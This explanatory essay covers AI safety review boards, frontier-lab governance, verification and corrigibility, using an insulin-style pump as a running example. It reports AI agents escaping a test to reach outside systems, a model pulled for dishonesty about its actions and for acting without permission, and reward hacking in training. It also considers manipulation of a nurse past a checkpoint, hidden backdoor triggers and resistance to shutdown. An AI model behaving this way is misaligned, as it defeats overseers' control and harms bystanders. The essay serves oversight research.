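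The pure dependability approach would support a narrower claim, that the pump never gives more than 100 units in any 24 hours. The board could accept this claim without knowing how often the model is wrong, if the dose record is complete. The claim would not cover a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistical testing could provide adequate assurance where a failure poses no immediate threat to life, but the pump does not meet that condition because an overdose can kill.

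Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes judging a system's operability and functionality separately. Operability means that the system meets fixed criteria. In his example, the software must turn on the ventilation when the temperature reading is above 70. Functionality is how likely the system is to perform its task, which an assessor estimates separately for each range of inputs. A board using this approach would assess the 100-unit limit under operability and the rate of dangerous proposals under functionality.

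Valiaveedu suggests describing each failure probability with a beta distribution, a curve that shows which values are plausible after a given number of successes and failures. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the average of the curve is (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). The model did not fail for any of the 320 patients with failing kidneys or the 2,880 other patients, so the averages are 0.31% and 0.03% respectively. They differ only because there is more evidence for the second group.

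The proposal also treats AI as a "dependent failure mode", so an assessor shouldn't assume that AI failures are independent of the rest of the system. It recommends "Guardian Angels", conventional systems that run in parallel and take over when the risk rises. These resemble the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, but Valiaveedu gives measured performance a larger role. The proposal's table for failure probabilities has no values in it, so an important part of the proposal remains untested.

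A board could use both approaches by keeping two claims in the safety case. The claim about the 100-unit limit would depend on the rule and the dose record, and the claim about dangerous doses would depend on the statistics. If new evidence discredited the model's test results, the claim about the limit would still stand.

### The objection about false precision

Some of these figures are little better than guesses, and multiplying them can make the result look more scientific than it is. An official who reads "19 in a million" may not realise that more than half of it is an allowance the board borrowed from the nuclear industry. A developer who knows the target can also adjust a few estimates until the result falls below it. Littlewood and Rushby concede part of the objection, writing that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection and that they have little idea what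 values assessors would choose in practice.

They reply that the numbers represent the assessors' beliefs and that writing them down lets others check each step. A board that leaves out the numbers still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and its members may be making very different assumptions without knowing it. The arithmetic also showed that a bed scale would make the pump much safer than a better dose rule would, which would have been hard to see from a list of safeguards.

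The reply holds if the board uses the numbers to test its decision, not as measurements. For the pump, the board can keep the 9 in a million for ordinary failures and vary the allowance for shared errors. If that allowance is below about 5 in a million, the whole ward meets the target. Between 5 and 18, only half the ward does, and above 18 even half the ward would exceed it. The board therefore needs good reasons to think the true figure is below 18 in a million, but it doesn't need to decide whether 10 is exactly right.

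## Review bodies for frontier AI

The hospital's board judges one pump on one ward. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might write software for one customer and answer medical questions for the next, and its developer can't list every use in advance. At the companies that build these models, managers and directors do most of a safety review board's work themselves.

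### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends the safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Navy's board also advises while someone else accepts the risk, but its members don't work for the programme manager, whereas the Safety Advisory Group's members work for the company that wants to release the model.

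The second body, the Safety and Security Committee, consists of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI (2025) gave it authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns. A report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), goes further and says the committee has the final say over new models, including GPT-6 Astra. Being able to delay a release indefinitely is close to having the final say, but only over decisions that reach the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it. It says the decisions from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" allows a model to skip both bodies, unlike a joint US weapon, which must go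 before its review boards.

When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they imposed an unusual legal duty on the new corporation's directors, who must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This excludes profit as a reason for release. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely cite it for or against most decisions.

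Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then send the decision and the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors.

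The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. A stricter check makes sense here because that reasoning could justify almost any release once a rival had released a similarly risky model.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. A public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors needs its own analysis on release. For a model that only staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the risks are significantly higher, so employees could be using the model before outsiders learn of those risks.

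Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the company's response plan. The framework lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so approval from one might be enough.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it sees | What it can do | Who has the last word |
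|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Risk levels and proposed safeguards | Recommend | OpenAI's leadership, under the committee's oversight |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors | Major releases | Delay a release | Reportedly the committee |
| Anthropic, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two company officers | The Risk Report and comments on it | Approve or refuse | These two, except when rivals' risks are a major reason |
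| Anthropic, board and Trust | Directors and trustees | The same report, usually after the decision | Approve or refuse in that one case | Both must approve |
| Google DeepMind, review councils | Internal company bodies | The plan for responding to an alert | Approve the plan | The councils, for that plan |

Companies sometimes refuse to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. Giving up a product that ignores instructions is easy, but a review body faces a harder test when customers want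 a model that its members distrust.

### What independence requires

A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints and pays them, what they can see and understand, and whether they can stop anything.

Anthropic does not allow outside reviewers, their superiors or their organisation to have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could still qualify. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them and can also demand a review. The Trust gained both powers only in April 2026, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

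Without such a demand, Anthropic must hold an external review only if two conditions are met. First, the report must cover a model that can replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version must omit information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and says it may later require the external review to come before the decision.

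Internal bodies also have problems with access and expertise. A committee that meets occasionally depends on staff to run tests and write up the results. Under OpenAI's first framework, the preparedness team did this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a board should know who produces its evidence and whether those people still have the time and authority to do so.

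OpenAI's committee gained expertise when Paul Christiano joined in September. He helped to develop the main method for training language models on human feedback, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models might threaten their makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it wanted only agreement. He also asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it is fair to judge his own committee by the same standard.

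Outside graders can compare companies but have no power over them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader tests and work with external testers. The index appeared in July, the same month that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because the index ranks companies against each other and OpenAI's assessments may still have been the best available. So a board can't treat a high rank as evidence that a particular safeguard works.

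### What a board could have asked before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached computer systems outside their intended limits, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release review would have come too late, because the incident happened during testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the lower level, High, needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those at the upper level, Critical, also needed them during development. A board that reviewed models only when the framework required safeguards could have left oversight of a High model's testing to the testers.

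The board would have had to treat the test itself as a deployment and list its hazards, including an agent acting on somebody else's computer. The people at risk from that hazard had not agreed to take part in the test and had no say in approving it. The US military requires user representatives to agree to high and serious risks, but that rule would not have covered bystanders.

The board could then have asked for evidence on a few points:

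- Which systems could the agents reach, including through services that the test environment itself relied on?
- Did the tasks reward an agent for getting a high score by any means?
- Who would notice an agent outside its limits, how soon, and what would happen if nobody answered the alarm?
- Did all the agents run in copies of one environment, so that a single flaw would release every one of them?
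- Had agents crossed a boundary in earlier tests, even harmlessly?

The third question needs the same timing check as the nurse's response to the pump. If the on-call engineer can't step in before an escaped agent could do damage, the test has to stop automatically.

The last question may have been the most useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if even a few of those incidents came before July, a board could have treated escapes as a recurring hazard instead of a remote possibility.

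eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the company's first response. It tightened its test environments and network access, paused its largest planned training run and began rewriting the framework. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal use in which a model could operate tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, although the next model may be a better attacker than the ones that failed.

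### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which can include cheating.

The documentation would cover three defences. Alignment training aims to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Developers would repair tasks that reward cheating, for example, and track how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Containment limits what the model can reach if it misbehaves anyway, and includes records that nobody can alter afterwards. Monitoring is meant to catch what the other two miss. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically,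 just as the pump returns to its default rate until a nurse responds.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's review procedure. Someone who did not write the safety case prepares a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and making a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

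| | Navy board's data package | OpenAI's proposed safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At least 45 days before the meeting | Before a training run starts or continues |
| Main content | Hazards graded by severity and probability, with mitigations | Arguments about alignment training, containment and monitoring |
| Challenge | Written findings by an independent board | A dissent report from inside the company |
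| Power to stop | The board advises and an official decides | Each senior reviewer has a veto |
| After a relevant change | A new review | A plan to pause every affected run |

The veto formally gives OpenAI's reviewers more power than the Navy's board has. However, a head of research who used it would delay research, and all the reviewers named answer to the same chief executive. The dissent report is promising because it gives someone the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. A similar document, the risk case proposed after the Nimrod crash, works best when an outsider writes it. OpenAI also holds the senior leader of each run accountable for its safety case, much as the military requires a named official to accept each risk, and factors this into the leader's performance reviews.

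The proposal lacks an equivalent of the Navy board's graded list of hazards. A reviewer could ask for one that gives each hazard, such as "an agent reaches an outside network", a severity, an estimated frequency, a list of working safeguards and a separate list of planned ones. Without those entries, the vetoes depend on each reviewer's idea of what is tolerable.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use of the finished model. The November post partly addresses this by requiring a review at each stage.

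### Embedded evaluators and the law

External oversight of frontier AI was once mostly a stated intention. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared proposed to explore oversight by third parties or boards. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, compares the terms of those agreements with Altman's promise.

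| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second study is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
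| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The evaluators have much less access than an employee. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, published by Head Topics, reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

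The restriction on interviews matters more than the short contracts. An evaluator reading a document sees what its author chose to record, but an engineer being interviewed might mention a test that nobody ran. thezvi also points out that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic commissions such an outside check about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

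Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in the summer, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A safety review board could use such a report, because it would at least show the limits of the evidence.

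OpenAI also described the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose weak assessments would face criticism but no legal penalty under it.

Legislation has so far led to more documents from developers than refusals by outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers severe harms, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, much like the conditions of use in the pump's safety case. The directors of OpenAI's Irish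 subsidiary oversee the risks for European purposes. But the framework allows OpenAI to consult outside experts without requiring it, and covers internal use in only some cases.

Companies have also proposed common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. A proposal from OpenAI, reported on 1 December, would require all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that it does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of refusing, but would not make a company's reviewers more independent of the company.

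### Reviewing a model with open-ended uses

A serious objection to applying military or medical review to frontier models at all is that nobody can list the hazards or estimate how often each situation will arise when millions of people use a model as they like. Reviewers can do both for a missile, which has one purpose, and for the pump, which delivers one drug. Without such an estimate, called an operational profile, a failure rate measured before release is weak evidence of the rate afterwards. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued of the framework's first version that testers can't bring out everything a model can do, whereas the internet eventually will. OpenAI accepts much of this point and treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

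The usual reply is that a board can review a bounded deployment instead of the model as a whole. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise limit a safety case to deployment "in a given context". If the hospital built its pump on a frontier model, the model might be able to write malware, but only a number could reach the motor, and the dose rule would check that number. The board could assess that arrangement without predicting what the model would do for a novelist or a hacker. A training run on computers with no internet connection is also a bounded deployment, and a board could review it before the model had any customers.

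This reply is convincing where something outside the model enforces the boundary. The July incident shows that the argument fails when the boundary does, so a board has to examine the boundary as closely as anything inside it. The reply is much weaker for a public release, where anyone with an account can use the model. A developer can still restrict which tools the model operates and who can use its most dangerous abilities. It can also argue about one threat at a time, as Anthropic recommends. For biological and chemical weapons, a developer would have to make a strong case that access to the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A ward drill can't test that claim, because it is about how attackers will behave.

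Reviewing deployments separately also misses the risks of sharing a model. If 500 hospitals used the same model, each board could carefully approve its own pump, and an update that made the model misread one kind of blood test would still affect all 500 on the same day. No board would have seen that risk in its data package, because the risk comes from the number of hospitals using the model. The developer knows that number, so it or a regulator would have to review the risk.

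## Can bounded behaviour be guaranteed?

Boards and regulators would find a system easier to assess if developers could guarantee its behaviour instead of estimating it. Behaviour is bounded if it stays within a stated limit. Whether anyone can guarantee this depends on what the limit covers and what the guarantee consists of.

### Four bounds and three kinds of guarantee

A limit can apply to a system's actions, the states it enters, the consequences for people or how often it fails. Establishing one of these limits doesn't establish the others.

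| Bound on | Example for the hospital's pump | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | No command sets a rate above 10 units an hour | The checkpoint's code |
| System states | The pump never gives more than 100 units in any 24 hours | The code and a complete dose record |
| Consequences | No patient ever has more than 40 units of the drug in the body | The code, the record and how fast each patient clears the drug |
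| Frequency of failure | The ward has at most one dangerous dose a year | Tests that resemble the ward |

Suppose more than 40 units in the body is harmful, and a patient with healthy kidneys clears 10% of the drug each hour. At an infusion rate of 4 units an hour, this patient never passes 40 units, because at that level the body removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it. The pump gives 96 units a day, which is within its daily limit of 100.

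Suppose the record shows healthy kidneys, but the patient's kidneys are failing and clear only 2.5% an hour. If the pump delivers at the same rate as before, the amount in the body passes 40 units after about 11.5 hours, when the pump has delivered only 46. A proof that the pump never delivers more than 100 units would still be correct, but it wouldn't protect this patient.

A guarantee can be a proof, a statistical statement or a promise of compensation. A proof shows that a limit holds in every case a mathematical model allows, so it is only as reliable as the model's match to the ward. A statistical statement, such as a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, allows for some failures. A supplier who promises to compensate injured patients has a reason to be careful, but the promise doesn't limit what the pump can do. The supplier may have made it because harm is unlikely or because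 the pump's price covers the expected claims.

Bensalem and colleagues rank statistical guarantees below both deterministic guarantees, which rule out failure altogether, and probabilistic guarantees, which rule it out with a certain probability. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice for systems with learned components because the environment is too uncertain, and they know of no practical way to obtain tight probabilistic guarantees.

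### The argument for a guarantee

A supplier who wanted to guarantee that the pump's model can't harm a patient could argue from five premises:

1. Every hazardous action has to pass the checkpoint.
2. The checkpoint's rule covers every hazard.
3. The rule sees the true state of the pump and the patient.
4. The checkpoint works correctly and nobody can alter it.
5. The safe state is safe.

If all five premises are true, the checkpoint refuses every hazardous action and the patient is safe after each refusal. The argument is attractive to a board mainly because it requires no assumptions about the model. However, it fails if any premise is false.

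### Routes around the checkpoint

Designers can only guard the routes they know about, and a model can act through people as well as machines. If the pump's screen displays the model's explanation of each proposal, a misleading explanation could persuade a nurse to give an extra dose by syringe, which would bypass the checkpoint. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached systems outside the limits their testers intended.

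The designer can respond by reducing the number of routes that need guarding. If the model can send only a number, and only to the checkpoint, it has no way to persuade anyone. Engineers can then prove that the software isolates the model's program from everything else. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites the HACMS programme of DARPA, a US military research agency, as evidence that this works on real machines. Its formally verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter. The failed attacks supported a formal proof, without which they would have shown little. The pump's designer could make a good case for the first premise, but would have to remove an explanation that nurses might have found useful.

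### Hazards the rule leaves out

A list of forbidden actions is likely to miss some. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every computer program that behaves in a given dangerous way, because someone can always write another program that does the same thing, for example by adding steps that have no effect.

A list of permitted actions avoids this problem. If the pump may run only at five rates that a doctor has approved, the checkpoint refuses everything else, including dangerous actions that nobody thought of. It also refuses harmless actions that nobody listed. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the equivalent limit for programs.

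For the pump, the list of permitted rates works only if each rate is safe for the patient who receives it. Four units an hour is safe for a patient with healthy kidneys but harmful if the kidneys are failing, so the rule has to include a condition about kidney function. A doctor can write that condition, but the hospital can't prove that its doctors have thought of every condition that matters. It can only have other people look for omissions and keep a record of how they searched.

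### What undecidability rules out

Results in computer science limit what can be verified about AI safety, but they don't show that verification is always impossible, as some writers conclude. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this to show that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. The proof takes any program and builds an agent that does something catastrophic if that program stops, and otherwise does nothing. Anyone who could always judge such agents correctly could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

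*Pandora's Toolbox* similarly concludes that no guardrail that judges programs by what they do can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one.

Neither result prevents engineers from verifying a particular system. No method can decide for every program whether it stops, but engineers can easily show that a program that adds up 24 numbers does. The pump's checkpoint is similarly easy to verify because it compares numbers and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. A guard can also block every dangerous program if it refuses whatever it can't verify. The theorem matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own software, because its guard will have to refuse some harmless programs or run them where they can do no damage.

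Limiting how long an agent runs can also help. Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised check can establish that an agent has no chance of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps. That seems too strong if the check works by sampling runs. An agent could draw a random 30-digit number and misbehave only if it matched a hidden value, and no practical number of runs would reveal this. A board should treat a certificate from sampled runs as a statistical guarantee, however few steps it covers.

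### When the rule sees the wrong state

Engineers sometimes write rules as if sensors were always right. Bensalem and colleagues describe a specification for an uncrewed aircraft that uses the horizontal distance to another aircraft without allowing for error in that distance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the effects of their actions, points out that errors in observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions, and that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety.

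If an error has a known maximum, the designer can allow for it. Suppose a blood test shows that a patient clears 10% of the drug an hour, and the test is never wrong by more than two percentage points. The rule can assume 8% and allow at most 3.2 units an hour, which keeps the amount in the body below 40 units. But this doesn't help if the laboratory tested someone else's blood, because that kind of error has no useful maximum.

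For learned components, Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each input before anyone relies on the output. They argue that a neural network can't earn even a statistical guarantee without one. Their monitor groups similar past cases, using features that the network has learned, and draws a box around each group. It accepts a decision if the new case falls in a box of good decisions and rejects it if the case falls in a box of bad ones. The aim is a guarantee of the form

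P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the highest error rate the claim allows and 1 − δ is the confidence. By the zero-failure rule, a box of 2,995 past patients with no errors would support an error rate below 0.1% for similar patients, with 95% confidence, and a smaller box would support a weaker claim. The hospital has to draw the boxes before it counts the cases, because a box drawn around successes will contain no failures.

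The hospital must also estimate how often the monitor will put a future patient in the wrong box. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two estimates to future work. Their proposal is a reasonable way to support the third premise, but it weakens that premise to say that the rule usually receives the true state. Any guarantee that depends on the premise then becomes statistical, even if engineers have proved everything else.

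### Proofs and the program that runs

Engineers often prove that a simplified model of a program is correct, but the program itself may differ from the model. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) tries to close this gap for a gate that controls AI agents. It first proves, in a simplified model, that the gate refuses actions when it fails. It also confirms that the dangerous configuration can occur in that model, since otherwise the proof would be worthless. A second tool then runs four checks on the function that makes the gate's decisions, covering every possible input. All four passed, and the finished product calls the same function.

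The four checks cover that decision function, but not the processor or a technician who has permission to install different software. Ammann makes the related point that when a proof passes between organisations, the recipient needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system it has received. The board could ask the hospital to calculate a digital fingerprint of the program on each pump and compare it with that of the verified version.

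Such proofs have also stayed rare because each project has needed so much expert work (*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, 2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical on a large scale, although it accepts proofs can't remove every risk. A checkpoint as short as the pump's is already practical to verify, so the fourth premise is probably the easiest of the five to support.

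### How long the safe state is safe

Some systems can't safely stop partway through a task. For example, a surgical robot can't freeze after it has opened an artery. Mateusz suggests in *Bounded AI might be viable* that such a robot should defer to a human surgeon when it is very uncertain and a mistake could do great harm. This helps only if a surgeon is ready to take over.

The pump has a safe state, its default rate of 1 unit an hour. Even a patient with failing kidneys never has more than 40 units in the body at that rate. But suppose the drug works only when there are at least 15 units in the body. A patient who clears 20% of the drug an hour has about 20 units in the body at the normal rate of 4 units an hour. After a switch to the default rate, the amount falls below 15 in about two hours.

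The fifth premise is therefore true for this patient only if somebody responds within two hours. The doctor's limit of 30 minutes leaves a good margin, but the guarantee now depends on how the hospital staffs the ward, so a supplier can't prove it by examining the pump.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from the machine to its effects on the world. Under this proposal, a guaranteed safe system needs three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest evidence is a proof covering every input. The paper also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of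 that limit that approaches the right value with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for the approach with the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer can also hide a trigger in a model that would be extremely hard to find without already knowing it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows what theory can achieve when engineers understand the forces involved. The main dispute is whether anyone can understand the surroundings of a general-purpose AI system that well.

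The pump shows both the method and the difficulty. The world model could be the equation

change in the amount per hour = r − k × A

where r is the infusion rate, A the amount in the body and k the fraction that the patient clears per hour. The specification is that A never exceeds 40. If A starts at or below 40, the verifier only has to check that r is at most 40 times the lowest possible k, because the amount then can't rise past 40. If every patient clears between 10% and 20% an hour, the highest safe rate is 4 units an hour.

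To include patients with failing kidneys, the model has to allow for a clearance of 2.5%, which lowers the highest safe rate to 1 unit an hour. At that rate, patients with healthy kidneys would have between 5 and 10 units in the body, less than the 15 they need. The wider model therefore supports a valid proof for every patient on the ward, but the rate it allows is too low to treat most of them.

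Critics of guaranteed safe AI think that in any open environment, a model broad enough to include everything that might happen will permit almost no useful action, and a narrower one will leave out something important. Some also complain that supporters cite well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is needed.

Supporters answer that a world model must be accurate but need not be precise. A model that puts a patient's clearance between 8% and 12% is enough for a useful proof. The hospital could measure each patient's clearance and let a monitor switch the pump to its default rate if later blood tests don't match the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems could learn such models themselves, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error in a simplified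 model. These are good replies for drug clearance, which doctors understand and can measure, but they are much weaker for a chatbot, because nobody has an equation for how a conversation affects the person having it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the approach since mid-2024, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical operations under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, because Dalrymple, then the director, expected general models to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved that part's £18 million to software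 tools for modelling and proof.

It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continued. In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in that area had been a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations.

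ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics, and it still lists medical devices as a possible application. But engineers can write an exact world model most easily for software, so success there wouldn't settle the dispute about open environments. Ammann herself says that as verification expands, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A board reviewing the pump's proof would have to spend most of its time on the figures of 40 units and 10% an hour, which come from medicine, not from the proof.

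### Limits that people can adjust

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, accepts provable limits only where designers fully know how a system behaves. His example is a self-driving car that may follow any learned policy as long as it can always stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. The full set of rules provably prevents collisions if every car obeys it, but the proof doesn't cover human drivers who ignore the rules.

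Without such a model, a circuit breaker can still limit the damage. Stock exchanges, for example, restrict how far prices can move. This requires no theory of why prices change, but Manheim points out that it gives much weaker assurance.

His own proposal, a dynamic safety envelope, lies between the two. Software monitors the situation for changes, and people adjust the limits when it detects one. People don't have to approve each action, so the system doesn't have to slow down to their speed. For example, a program that bans accounts spreading automated propaganda could pause if the accounts' behaviour suddenly changes, until a person finds out whether someone is trying to trick it into banning innocent users.

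The hospital could use the same idea by reducing the pump's maximum rate from 4 units an hour to 3 when blood tests show that patients are clearing the drug more slowly. Adjustable limits make the fourth premise harder to defend, because someone might raise a limit by mistake. The designer could avoid this by fixing an outer limit and allowing only reductions below it. The software might also miss a gradual change. Manheim called the approach a stopgap and knew of no existing system that used it.

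### An agent that preserves its off switch

The five premises place every safeguard outside the model. Nayebi instead tries to prove that the agent itself will let people correct it or switch it off, a property researchers call corrigibility. Under the 2015 definition he uses, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown switch, and doesn't try to get them to press it. Any agents it creates must also respect shutdown. Otherwise, it does its job.

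Nayebi shows that no single reward can produce all of this in every environment. An agent that expects more reward from continuing will resist being switched off. He therefore gives the agent five scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety failure.

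For example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so acting loses 2 × 7 = 14 points. Waiting already gets the top score for keeping the switch available, so acting can't gain points there. Acting could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 13 in total. An agent that maximises its total will therefore always wait.

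That theorem covers a single decision. Another extends the result to many rounds and allows for small errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. They involve the discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Nayebi requires three safety margins to be larger than

2Bγ / (1 − γ)

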